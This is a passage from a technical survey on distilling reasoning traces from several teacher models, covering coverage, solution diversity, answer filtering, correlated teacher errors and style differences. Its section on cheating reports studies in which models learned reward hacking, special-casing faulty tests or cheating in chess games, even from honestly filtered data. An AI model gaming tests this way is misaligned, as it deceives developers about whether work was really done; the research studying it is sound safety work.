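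Mixing without selection is therefore a hedge for a developer who doesn't know which teacher suits the student. It avoids the worst result, which for Qwen3-14B was 54.1 with Phi-4 as the teacher, but gives up the best. It is much less useful to a developer who has run a pilot. The loss comes from choosing traces blindly, since the 33 candidates did include good ones. When Yang and colleagues chose among them with a score measuring fit to the student, the results matched or beat the best single teacher.

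Training on all 55,000 traces beat training on the best single teacher's traces for three students, by 13 points in Llama's case. Yang and colleagues suggest that Llama had seen little reasoning text before and needed more data. The two students that did worse with all the traces, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B, were already the strongest. Shen and colleagues also found that combining teachers' traces helped the weakest student but not the stronger ones. But the combined set was four times the size of the single-teacher sets in one study and 11 times in the other, and weak students may just need more data of any kind. Training Llama on 11 traces per problem from QwQ-32B alone might have helped it as much, or more.

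### More questions, more samples or more teachers

A developer can vary a set of 31,600 traces in several ways. One teacher could answer 31,600 questions once each, or 1,975 questions 16 times each. Four teachers could each answer the same 7,900 questions. The first option gives the student the most problems, the second gives it many attempts at each problem by one teacher, and the third gives it attempts at each problem by different teachers.

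Guha and colleagues tested the options that need only one teacher, with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. They ranked dozens of question sources by how well each trained the student alone, then drew equal numbers of questions from the top 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. In a separate test, they varied the number of answers per question. All the training sets were the same size, and the scores are averages over benchmarks in the same subject as the training data.

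| Test | Subject | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of question sources | Mathematics | 60.1 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 50.3 |
| | Code | 23.1 | 27.3 | 24.2 | 21.8 | 20.8 |
| | Science | 42.0 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 41.4 | 40.3 |
| Answers per question | Mathematics | 66.0 | – | 62.6 | – | 63.6 |
| | Code | 26.5 | – | 27.3 | – | 25.9 |
| | Science | 47.5 | – | 49.6 | – | 49.7 |

Mixing 16 question sources gave the worst results in all three subjects, and no subject gained from more than two. These results don't show that varied questions are bad in themselves, because each larger mix also added lower-ranked sources. Adding teachers from best to worst likewise lowers their average quality as their variety increases.

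The number of answers per question made less difference. Mathematics scores were highest with one answer per question and science scores with four or 16, but the gaps are only two or three points, and the standard errors on the mathematics scores are about one point each. Guha and colleagues call four answers the best choice for mathematics in their main text, but one answer scores highest in their full results. They still used 16 for the final dataset to make it larger.

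*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) took this much further. A small model, Qwen3-4B with its long reasoning switched off, made 64,000 attempts at mathematics problems. The researchers divided the attempts in six ways, from 16,000 problems with four attempts each to 500 problems with 128 each, and kept the correct ones. Across four base models and five benchmarks, the average score hardly changed. The number of traces left after filtering was only roughly equal, but if the student needed a wide range of problems at this scale, a 32-fold cut in their number would surely have lowered the score.

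One teacher can supply a lot of useful data from a modest set of questions, so a second teacher is worth using only if it adds more than another batch of samples from the first would.

One experiment, in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025), compared these directly, but the student trained on critiques of 100 attempted solutions to a single problem, not on the solutions themselves. When the attempts came from ten different models, the student averaged 42.2 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.7 when they all came from Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and 37.6 when they all came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Because the number of solutions was the same each time, this is the clearest result in favour of several models. But the paper attributes part of the gain to "richer error types", which are useful to a student learning to critique, while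 a student that imitates the traces would copy those mistakes. The experiment also tested only two models on their own, so another single model might have matched the mix.

### Coverage

A second teacher has its strongest claim to a place in the pool when it solves problems that the first can't. Coverage is the share of problems for which the pool has at least one trace that passes the answer filter. If teacher $k$ solves problem $i$ with probability $q_{ik}$ per attempt, and the developer samples $n_k$ attempts from it, the expected coverage of $N$ problems is

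$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-\prod_k (1-q_{ik})^{n_k}\right]$$

The product is the chance that every attempt by every teacher fails. With a single teacher making $n$ attempts, coverage is that teacher's pass@n on the training problems.

Suppose there are four problems and a budget of eight attempts at each. Teacher A is nearly twice as good as teacher B overall, but almost never solves problem 4.

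| Problem | A's success rate | B's success rate | Covered by 8 attempts from A | Covered by 4 from A and 4 from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% | 99.6% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 1% | 50% | 7.7% | 94.0% |
| Average | 58% | 30% | 77% | 97% |

Giving half the attempts to the weaker teacher raises coverage from 77% to 97%, but it produces fewer usable traces, about 14 out of 32 instead of 18. The gain in coverage comes entirely from problem 4. If B were as bad at it as A is, splitting the attempts would lower coverage slightly, to 75%.

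The example also shows why sampling one teacher repeatedly can be disappointing. A's new successes fall mostly on problems it has already solved, so eight attempts cover fewer than the 99.9% of problems they would cover if A had the same 58% chance on each. *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (2026) reports that, in practice, the chance of getting at least one correct solution from $n$ samples grew much more slowly than $1-(1-p)^n$, the figure for independent attempts with an average success rate of $p$. The paper also found that slightly rewording the teacher's prompt, which is easier to try than running a second model, made its samples more varied.

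How much coverage extra teachers can add depends on the problems. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, every teacher solved between 191 and 198 of the 200 BOBA problems within 16 attempts. QwQ solved 195, so the other three teachers could add at most five, and coverage can hardly explain why the union beat QwQ for the 8B student. The S1K problems were harder, and each teacher solved only 161 to 169 of them. This left the union more room to add problems, but its lead for the 8B student was only half a point larger than on BOBA.

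It is also unclear how much a student gains from the extra problems. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 444 problems, all of which it could already solve at least seven times out of eight, and it still improved on benchmarks it had not trained on. They conclude that students mostly learn how to organise a long solution, and much less about particular problems. If that's right, a student may not gain much from a second teacher that adds traces for the hardest 5% of a problem set.

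Li and colleagues found some evidence that hard problems are more useful for training. They used disagreement between the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and a model without long reasoning as a rough sign that a question was hard. With 10,000 examples, their Llama student averaged 47.6 over four benchmarks when trained on questions chosen this way and 46.4 when trained on random ones. With 500,000 examples, however, the student scored nearly two points higher when trained on random questions.

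### Telling solution methods apart

Two traces can differ in every sentence and still use the same method. Counting traces, or even counting teachers, can therefore overstate how many ways of solving a problem the student sees. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, proposed a measure that compares the steps of two solutions and ignores their wording. A language model first summarises each trace as a short list of steps. An embedding model then turns each step into a vector, so that steps with similar meanings point in similar directions. If the shorter list has steps $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and the longer one has steps $b_1, \dots, b_n$, the divergence is

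$$D(A,B) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\,\min_{j}\,\bigl(1-\cos(a_i, b_j)\bigr)$$

In words, the formula finds the closest match in the longer solution for each step of the shorter one, and averages the distances.

In the earlier problem of counting the integers below 1000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5, one trace subtracts the even numbers, subtracts the multiples of 5 and adds back the multiples of 10. A longer trace might do the same and then check the method on the numbers up to 20. Each of the first trace's three steps has a near-exact match in the longer one, at distances of perhaps 0.05, 0.10 and 0.06, so the divergence is 0.07. A trace that counts by last digits has no step resembling a subtraction, so its distances might be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, for a divergence of 0.5. The matching runs only from the shorter list to the longer, so extra detail doesn't count as a new method. Neither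 does a change in the order of the steps.

Ju and colleagues took 1,600 mathematics problems from OpenThoughts, each with at least ten solutions by QwQ-32B, and had a language model judge how varied the solutions were. For 58% of the problems, all the solutions followed essentially one strategy, so sampling the same teacher again often yields the same approach in different words.

That figure depends heavily on the judge, though. In another test, the team used their measure to pick the two most different solutions to each of 100 problems from the same set, and a separate judge decided whether the strategies differed. They did in 53% of cases, compared with 27% for random pairs and 40% for pairs chosen by comparing the full texts. But if 58% of the problems had only one strategy, no measure could have found a differing pair for more than about 42%. The two judges must have used different standards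 for what counts as a different strategy.

The 58% figure is also not evidence that a second teacher would help, because all the solutions came from QwQ. Some problems have only one natural method, which any competent teacher will use.

Varied methods can also appear within a single trace, as when a model tries one approach, abandons it and checks its answer another way. Li and colleagues had a language model label the strategies in each of DeepSeek-R1's traces, then favoured traces with five to eight strategies. They compared this with other ways of choosing 10,000 examples for the same Llama student. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the student scored 47.3 with varied strategies, 46.4 with random examples, 45.7 with questions spread evenly over clusters of similar meaning, and 42.4 with questions spread evenly over subject areas. Variety in the reasoning therefore helped more than variety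 in the questions. The advantage over random examples was only about a point, and for a Qwen student it had almost disappeared by 500,000 examples.

Other evidence is only correlational. *Exploring Solution Divergence and Its Effect on Large Language Model Problem Solving* (2025) reports that models whose solutions vary more tend to have higher pass@1 and pass@10. Stronger models may simply be able to use more methods, so the correlation doesn't show that training on varied solutions would make a model stronger.

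### Pass@k and reinforcement learning

Varied solutions may improve pass@k more than pass@1. A student that solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ per attempt succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p_i)^k$. This probability rises steeply when $p_i$ is small and levels off as $p_i$ grows. Raising the success rate on one problem from 0% to 50% therefore increases average pass@k far more than lowering the rate on another from 100% to 50% reduces it.

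In the simple mixture described earlier, this means the mixed student's pass@k is at least the weighted average of the single-teacher students' pass@k. Suppose one teacher's method always works on half the problems and never on the rest, and another teacher's method does the reverse. A student of either teacher has a pass@1 and a pass@16 of 50%. A student that picks between the methods at random also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@16 is over 99.99%.

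Ju and colleagues found a much milder version of this. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 problems with three dissimilar solutions each, and separately on 300 problems with one solution each. Both runs made 12 passes over 300 examples, so data size and training steps match. Pass@1 was about the same. Pass@16 was 2.8 points higher on average with three solutions per problem, and 5 points higher on AIME 2024, which is about one and a half problems. However, the team chose the 100 problems for their varied solutions and the 300 at random, so some of the gain may come from the problems themselves.

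Pass@16 matters when a checker, such as a test suite for code, can pick out the right answer from 16 attempts. It also matters if reinforcement learning follows, because the student has no success to learn from when every attempt at a problem fails. A student with a higher pass@k can therefore learn from more problems, even if its pass@1 starts no higher.

A result in *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026), which describes a reasoning model for telecommunications, fits this account. The developers fine-tuned one version of the model on traces from a single teacher and another on traces from several, using the same number of examples for each, and then trained both with reinforcement learning.

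| Training data | Stage | TeleMath | TeleLogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher | After fine-tuning | 72.0 | 59.0 |
| | After reinforcement learning | 65.2 | 72.9 |
| Several teachers | After fine-tuning | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| | After reinforcement learning | 75.0 | 75.0 |

After fine-tuning, the single-teacher version scored higher on TeleMath and much higher on TeleLogs. After reinforcement learning, the several-teacher version was ahead on both benchmarks. The paper attributes this to the diversity of the teachers. But the number of teachers wasn't the only difference, because the several-teacher data also came from more sources and used generators matched to each type of task, while the single teacher was a generic one. Reinforcement learning also lowered the single-teacher version's TeleMath score by seven points, which is odd and may mean that run had problems. That drop accounts for part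 of the reversal on TeleMath.

### The missing control

None of the experiments on imitating traces compares several teachers with an equal number of samples from the best one. A developer could run that comparison fairly cheaply. With 5,000 problems, the best teacher would write four solutions to each, and the four best teachers would write one each. That makes 20,000 traces in both sets, and the students would train on them for the same number of steps. A few choices would make the result easier to interpret:

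- Choose the best teacher on separate problems, so that it doesn't benefit from hindsight.
- Start with problems for which both sets have four correct traces, which takes coverage out of the comparison. Then repeat the test with every problem that either set solves, to see what coverage adds.
- Measure pass@16 as well as pass@1, and measure both again after reinforcement learning if the project includes it.

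*Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (2026) uses a similar control for traces that several teachers write together. It compares a group of different models with copies of one model sampled at different temperatures (settings that control how random the output is).

Until someone runs this test for ordinary union training, taking more samples from the best teacher seems the safer default. A second teacher is easiest to justify on problems the first one keeps failing, where the second teacher's traces add something that more samples from the first would rarely provide.

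## Filtering the traces and the errors that remain

A second teacher helps most on problems that the first keeps failing, but hard problems also produce the most wrong solutions. Developers therefore check traces before training on them. Most of these checks cover only the final answer, so traces that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning still pass.

Tian and colleagues ran an unusually full set of checks. Their teacher models had to retry until a response scored at least 0.9 out of 1, and the scoring method depended on the kind of data.

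| Data | How they scored a response | What passes at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Math-Verify, a rule-based answer checker, then a small Qwen model if needed | A matching answer |
| Code | Share of up to ten test cases passed | Nine tests out of ten, or every test if there are fewer |
| Science | A small Qwen model's rating of similarity to the reference answer | A near match |
| Instruction following | Share of the stated constraints met | At least 90% of constraints |
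| Chat and general reasoning | A reward model's rating of coherence, correctness and helpfulness | A high rating |

The 0.9 threshold is stricter for some kinds of data than for others. A program that fails one of ten tests scores 0.9 and stays in the pool, while a program that fails one of nine scores about 0.89 and is removed. For chat, a score of 0.9 means only that another model rated the response highly.

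### Answer matching and unit tests

Matching answers is hard because teachers write the same answer in many forms. Guha and colleagues used Math-Verify to refilter a dataset of 114,000 examples that a language model had already checked, and 83,000 passed. The student trained on those scored 22.7 on AIME 2025, compared with 44.0 for the student trained on the full set. The smaller set may account for some of that gap, but a strict matcher probably also rejects many correct traces. The same problem affects grading, where a different answer extractor lowered the better student's score from 44.0 to 31.3.

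Reference answers can be wrong too. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and judged 16 of the official answers incorrect or unphysical. When the reference answer is wrong, an answer filter discards correct solutions and keeps any that reproduce the mistake.

A filter for code can catch only the errors its tests expose, so a program that handles just the tested inputs will pass. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies this kind of reward hacking, or satisfying a check without doing the task. After filtering, about 1.2% of the traces that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote for the paper's training set still showed reward hacking.

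Where a problem has no tests, a developer can ask a model to write some and use them to filter the traces. Guha and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini and saw no benefit. A student trained on 16,000 filtered examples scored 36.0 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 38.5 for one trained on 16,000 unfiltered examples.

### Model judges

A model judge can check the steps in a solution, not just the final answer. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models find the wrong steps in 200 solutions to advanced competition problems, using balanced F1, which rewards a judge for both catching wrong steps and accepting correct ones. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 out of 100, and the next best single judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 73.7. Three copies of GPT-OSS-120B that judged separately and then reached a consensus beat Opus at 8 to 16 percent of its cost. GPT-OSS-120B is also an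 open model, which matters because the terms of many closed models restrict their use in producing training data.

A judge's diagnosis can also help repair a trace. Wang and colleagues had a model retry 877 of its own flagged solutions. It got 76.2% right when it saw a description of each defect, compared with 71.2% when it saw only where the defects were.

Judges have a harder job after an answer filter, though, because the remaining traces all end in correct answers. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight judges 237 physics solutions, of which 154 had correct answers. On those 154, the judges' average balanced accuracy at separating flawed from clean reasoning was 0.586, where guessing gives 0.5. Telling them the correct answer raised it only to 0.597. Knowing the answer helped judges flag solutions with wrong answers, but an answer filter already removes those.

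Seven judges flagged 39 percentage points fewer flawed solutions when the researchers presented a solution's own wrong answer as the reference answer than when they gave no reference answer. A developer who adds a judge after an answer filter therefore loses little by withholding the reference answer. The choice of judge matters more. Without the reference answer, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.844 over all the solutions, and the two weakest judges scored about 0.53.

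### When two teachers agree

Many problems have no trusted answer. For these, a developer with several teachers can keep only those on which the teachers agree. The AIMO-2 team effectively did this when it treated the most common answer among its two teachers' attempts as correct. This works less well when the teachers make the same mistakes.

Suppose two teachers each answer 80% of 1,000 problems correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over ten possible wrong answers per problem, both are wrong on 40 problems and give the same wrong answer on only four. If instead the second teacher gives the same wrong answer as the first on 100 problems, its other 100 errors are on problems that the first solves.

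| | Independent errors | Half of errors repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 700 |
| Same wrong answer | 4 | 100 |
| Problems kept | 644 | 800 |
| Wrong among those kept | 0.6% | 12.5% |

The teachers agree more often in the second case, so a high agreement rate alone doesn't show that the data is clean. In the earlier counting problem, for example, any teacher that doesn't add back the multiples of 10 will get the same wrong answer, 301.

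Models from different families share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a link between the models. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors than pairs of weak ones, which is a drawback for pooling because developers want accurate teachers.

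*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. That comparison covered only 46 questions, and the paper describes it as exploratory.

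These figures come largely from multiple-choice questions, where two wrong models often give the same answer by chance. If each picked at random from three wrong options, they would match a third of the time. Chance matches are much rarer when the answer can be any integer, so the 12.5% in the example illustrates the risk more than it estimates its size.

A developer can measure how much the teachers' errors overlap on problems with known answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates this overlap into two rates: how often both models are wrong when at least one is, and how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rates are 11% and 10% for the independent teachers above, and 33% and 100% for the teachers with shared errors.

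Agreement filtering has another drawback for a pool of teachers. If only one teacher can solve a problem, the teachers will rarely agree on the right answer, so the filter removes the problems that made a second teacher worth adding.

### Perplexity, repeated phrases and benchmark problems

Other filters don't test whether a trace is correct. Tian and colleagues' perplexity filter mostly catches garbled or unusual writing, so a fluent false statement can easily pass it. They set a separate cut-off for each of their three teachers. A single cut-off would have removed more from whichever teacher wrote least like the scoring model, even if its reasoning was no worse.

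They also removed any run of 20 tokens that occurred more than 20 times, to cut down on stock phrases. They checked that each response contained both a reasoning part and an answer part.

Developers also remove training problems that resemble the test problems, since a student that has seen a benchmark's questions will score too well on it. Tian and colleagues removed exact copies, and then any query with an embedding similarity above 0.9 to a test question. Guha and colleagues compared the wording instead, dropping a question if it shared a run of 13 tokens with a test question or was at least 75% similar to one by a measure based on their longest common subsequence of characters. To test this rule, they built a set of 3,092 contaminated questions, many of them reworded, and 3,000 clean ones. The rule missed 12 of the contaminated questions and wrongly removed 1.4% of the clean ones.

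### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A trace with a correct answer can still contain a false step. Two mistakes may cancel out, or a mistake may not affect the result. The teacher may also guess the answer and write a justification to fit it. In a physics example from Yeadon and colleagues, a model had to say whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model argued that the amplitude falls and answered "down". The frequency does fall, but because the mute adds mass, so the model gave the right answer with an argument about the wrong quantity.

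Of the 154 solutions with correct answers in the researchers' sample, 24 (16%) contained at least one false step, but only two (1.3%) lacked a valid argument for their answer. Among the other 22, the model repaired the mistake or made it on a path it later abandoned in eight, the mistake concerned a side remark in seven, and it was a slip that didn't change the answer in seven. The models were strong, and the researchers had asked for tidy numbered steps. Raw reasoning traces, with their false starts, probably contain more errors.

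Rates like these also depend on what counts as an error. Yeadon and colleagues counted harmless slips but not missing steps. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), annotators count a solution as flawed if it skips an essential step, but may ignore slips that don't affect the answer.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, avoided human judgement by using artificial word problems for which a program can check every step. They trained a model only on valid traces. On problems like those in training, almost every correct answer came with a valid trace. On the hardest problems, which needed more steps than any in training, 31.6% of correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of these traces had no arithmetic or formatting errors and were invalid only because a step used the wrong quantities. The model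 had just 124 million parameters, and the problems have only 23 possible answers, so lucky correct answers were more likely than in most mathematics datasets.

The rise with difficulty should carry over to larger models, because sound solutions become scarcer while lucky ones don't. Suppose a teacher reasons soundly, and so gets the right answer, with probability $s$, and its flawed attempts reach the right answer with probability $g$. Among the traces that pass an answer filter, the flawed share is

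$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s+(1-s)\,g}$$

If $g$ is 5%, about 0.6% of the passing traces are flawed for a problem that the teacher solves soundly 90% of the time, compared with 49% for one that it solves soundly only 5% of the time. Retrying until a trace passes, as Tian and colleagues did, brings more of these harder problems into the pool, and nearly half of their traces would be flawed. If a second teacher that soundly solves the same problem half the time made as many attempts, the flawed share of the two teachers' passing traces would fall to about 12%. This reduction is a better reason to add a teacher than coverage alone, since even a weak solver will cover almost any problem with a short answer if it makes enough attempts.

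### Whether filtering makes a better student

Guha and colleagues tested filters with DeepSeek-R1 as the only teacher. They generated 63,200 answers in each subject, applied one filter at a time, and trained a student on 31,600 of the answers that passed. For comparison, they trained one student on a random 31,600 and another on all 63,200. The table gives each student's average score on benchmarks in the subject it was trained on.

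| Filter | Mathematics | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all 63,200) | 65.6 | 27.4 | 51.9 |
| Random selection | 64.8 | 25.1 | 48.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini judges the answer correct | 61.4 | 25.5 | 46.4 |
| Answer agrees with the majority | 62.3 | 26.6 | 47.1 |
| Longest answers | 63.9 | 26.9 | 48.8 |
| Shortest answers | 63.7 | 26.5 | 47.5 |
| Text classifier | 62.8 | 27.2 | 47.7 |

No filter clearly beat keeping everything, and in mathematics and science none beat random selection. The team left answer filtering out of its final recipe.

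That was a reasonable decision for their pipeline, but the test is weaker evidence about checking against known answers. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker reasoner than R1, and it had no reference answer, so it may well have rejected correct solutions to hard problems. The unfiltered set also had the advantage of being twice as large.

In an earlier OpenThoughts experiment, a 32-billion-parameter student averaged 64.5 when trained on verified data and 62.1 on unverified data, but a 7-billion-parameter student did worse with verification, at 41.9 against 45.0. Perhaps the smaller student mainly needed examples of long reasoning, right or wrong, while the larger one benefited more from correct ones. One pair of runs at each size is too little evidence to confirm this.

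Experiments that deliberately train on wrong traces suggest why filtering often matters so little. Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B attempt each of 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times, which produced 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect solutions. They trained students on one set or the other. Students trained only on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of students trained on correct ones. They even improved on the training problems, for which they had seen only wrong answers. Adding wrong traces also helped when correct ones were scarce. A small student trained on 512 correct traces averaged 20.4%, and adding five times as many incorrect ones raised that to 26.4%.

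This fits Yu and colleagues' view that a student mainly learns how to organise a long solution, since a solution with one mistake can still show that organisation. However, hard problems produce more wrong attempts, so the incorrect set had a larger share of hard problems, which may have offset some of the harm from the errors.

A student model can tolerate only so much error in its traces. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model on traces that belonged to entirely different problems. It still answered 82% of problems correctly at the difficulty it had trained on, but on harder ones it did barely better than always answering zero. When they shuffled 10% of each trace, accuracy hardly changed. When they shuffled 30%, accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 58.0% to 27.8%.

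Accurate answers can also hide faulty reasoning that a student has learned from its traces. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), students trained on incorrect traces paired with correct answers gave the best final answers on one question-answering task, but their intermediate steps were worse. A developer who wants people to be able to rely on the student's reasoning has a reason to filter out incorrect traces, even if benchmark scores don't improve.

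### Three teachers and an inconclusive audit

Filtering made a large difference in a study that pooled three teachers. Feng (September 2026), in *Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit*, trained a very small student (64 million parameters) to make decisions from restaurant reviews. The student had to say whether the reviews supported a claim, refuted it or gave too little information, and to either answer or abstain when asked for a recommendation.

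Command R7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Granite 4.1 8B each wrote one response to each of 4,330 items. Feng used 353 human-labelled items to train a classifier that estimated whether a response's decision was correct, and kept responses that scored at least 0.41. If no response to an item passed, Feng kept the highest-scoring valid one. This left 8,578 of the 12,990 responses.

The filter raised the student's accuracy from 46.8% to 66.0%. This is consistent with the mathematics results. The student here was learning to choose among a few labels, so a wrong label directly taught it the wrong choice. When a long derivation ends in a wrong answer, that answer is only a small part of the text the student trains on.

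A variant that also gave more weight to higher-scoring responses reached 63.4%, but much of that accuracy came from labeling claims as having too little information. It identified no refuted claims in any of the three training runs. In two of them, it gave all 167 test claims the "too little information" label, which was correct for 89. The student trained on unfiltered responses also missed every refuted claim. A student trained directly on the source labels, without a teacher, had lower accuracy (58.8%) but the best balance across the five labels.

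Feng then checked whether the evidence supported what the students wrote. Two annotators examined 20 outputs from each student, all of which gave a positive decision. The evidence supported four of the filtered student's answers, one of the unfiltered student's and none of the weighted student's. But the outputs came from a single training run, and each student's sample could cover different test items. The overlap between samples wasn't recorded. Feng had also changed the sampling plan after seeing the automatic results, though before the annotators began. The audit therefore can't establish whether filtering made the students' explanations better or worse grounded in evidence. A fairer test would compare all the students' explanations of the same items.

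### Cheating learned from acceptable solutions

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout found that a student can learn to cheat even if every solution it trains on is honest. They used programming problems that each included one incorrect test, so a program could pass all the tests only by treating that case specially. They prompted a model in a way that encouraged such hacks, threw out every solution that contained one, and trained the model on the honest solutions with the encouragement removed from the prompt. The model then cheated more than it had before training.

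The likely explanation is the reasoning that came before the honest code. According to *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, half of the traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noticed that a test was wrong. The final programs were acceptable, but the student was also learning to think about the tests. The judge that screened the data could have missed some cheating solutions, but the team first saw the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.

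The same model was both teacher and student, so the effect may be weaker when the two come from different model families. The effect still gives developers a reason to screen the reasoning as well as the output, for example by searching for mentions of test cases.

This differs from the result in *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, where a model trained on examples of cheating then attempted hacks in 94% of chess games. Its developers had filtered out harmful advice, but the training outputs still showed cheating, which a stricter filter could have caught. Screening the text also has limits. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a tendency to cheat can pass between copies of one base model through number sequences alone.

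### How filtering changes the pool

An answer filter also indirectly determines how much of the pool each teacher supplies. Suppose teachers A and B each make four attempts at every problem in a set of 100 easy and 100 hard ones. Teacher A solves the easy problems 90% of the time and the hard ones 50% of the time, while teacher B solves them 80% and 10% of the time.

| | Attempts | Correct on easy problems | Correct on hard problems | Share of filtered pool |
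|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 800 | 360 | 200 | 61% |
| Teacher B | 800 | 320 | 40 | 39% |

Before filtering, each teacher supplies half of the traces, and half of the traces are about hard problems. After filtering, A supplies 61% of the traces, and only 26% are about hard problems. A supplies five-sixths of the hard-problem traces, so the student sees a mix of the two teachers' traces mostly on easy problems. In the AIMO-2 data, where the two teachers' pass rates were closer, filtering raised DeepSeek-R1's share only slightly, from about 81% to 84%.

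Answer filters also favour problems with short, checkable answers. When Guha and colleagues removed proof questions from one dataset, the student's overall average fell from 41.9 to 39.4, although the science score rose and the drop in the code score was very uncertain.

A developer can restore the balance by keeping at most one or two correct traces per teacher for each problem and sampling more on hard problems. Teacher B would need about ten attempts for each success on a hard problem, and more of those successes would be lucky. Requiring every teacher to pass each problem, as in Tian and colleagues' final dataset, gives the teachers equal numbers of traces but discards problems that only one of them can solve. If the pool is meant to widen coverage, it makes more sense to let the teachers' shares vary by problem and to check most carefully the hard problems that only one teacher solved.

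## When the teachers' reasoning styles differ

Correct traces from different teachers can differ greatly in style. One model may solve a problem in thirty clipped sentences, while another uses more than a hundred and expresses doubt several times. With union training, the student has to predict both styles. If it reasons badly in one of them, its accuracy can fall even though every trace in the pool is correct.

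### How much the styles differ

Length is the easiest difference to measure. In *Learning to Reason*, Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025) collected 242,000 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B had both answered correctly. R1's responses averaged about 15,500 tokens and GPT-OSS's about 3,500. If a training set had equal numbers of traces from the two models, about 82% of its tokens would come from R1.

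Reasoning length can also vary within a model family, though. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports the average length of reasoning per step for models working through clinical cases. GLM 4.7 averaged 1,329 words per step, and its successor GLM 5 averaged 331. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 789, and its Speciale variant averaged 1,829.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compares 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic questions. Besides trace length, it measures repetition (the share of sentences that nearly duplicate an earlier one) and backtracking (the number of steps that reverse or abandon an approach, as counted by a model judge). The table gives the ranks of six of the models, where 1 means the shortest traces, the least repetition or the least backtracking.

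| Model | Length | Repetition | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Magistral-Small | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| QwQ-32B | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 8 | 6 |

R1 wrote some of the longest traces but ranked only in the middle for backtracking, so backtracking alone doesn't explain trace length. GPT-OSS-120B and Magistral-Small have similar profiles, yet Magistral-Small was the better teacher for every student in Yang and colleagues' 55 pairings, so these measures evidently don't capture everything that affects how well a model teaches.

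Step size is harder to measure. *TRACE* (2026) reports token and sentence counts that average 17 tokens per sentence for GPT-OSS-120B, 22 for DeepSeek-R1 and 28 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. R1's traces were more than five times as long as GPT-OSS's, mostly because they had four times as many sentences. But a sentence is only a rough proxy for a step. The same counts give QwQ-32B 130 tokens per sentence, probably because the sentence splitter mishandled its equations and line breaks.

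Models also divide their effort differently. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), DeepSeek V4 spent 53% of its correct traces on planning, checking and exploring, rather than carrying out a chosen line of mathematics. GLM and Kimi spent 80% on these activities.

Teachers also differ in their formatting and stock phrases. Qwen models tend to set out mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, which small Llama models rarely do. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* that GPT-OSS-120B tends to begin with "We need to", while Qwen3-8B tends to begin with "Okay, let's see". Such habits are distinctive enough to identify a model. In *Your thoughts tell who you are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe the differences between two models' traces, then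 used those differences to predict which model wrote a new trace. Across 12 open models, the predictions were right 80 to 100% of the time.

### What union training aims at

Let $w_k$ be teacher $k$'s share of the traces for problem $s$, and let $P_k$ give the probability that this teacher would write a particular text (counting only traces that pass the filter). Drawing a trace from the pool amounts to picking a teacher with probability $w_k$ and then taking one of its traces. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the student's predictions match this process exactly. For the next token, that means

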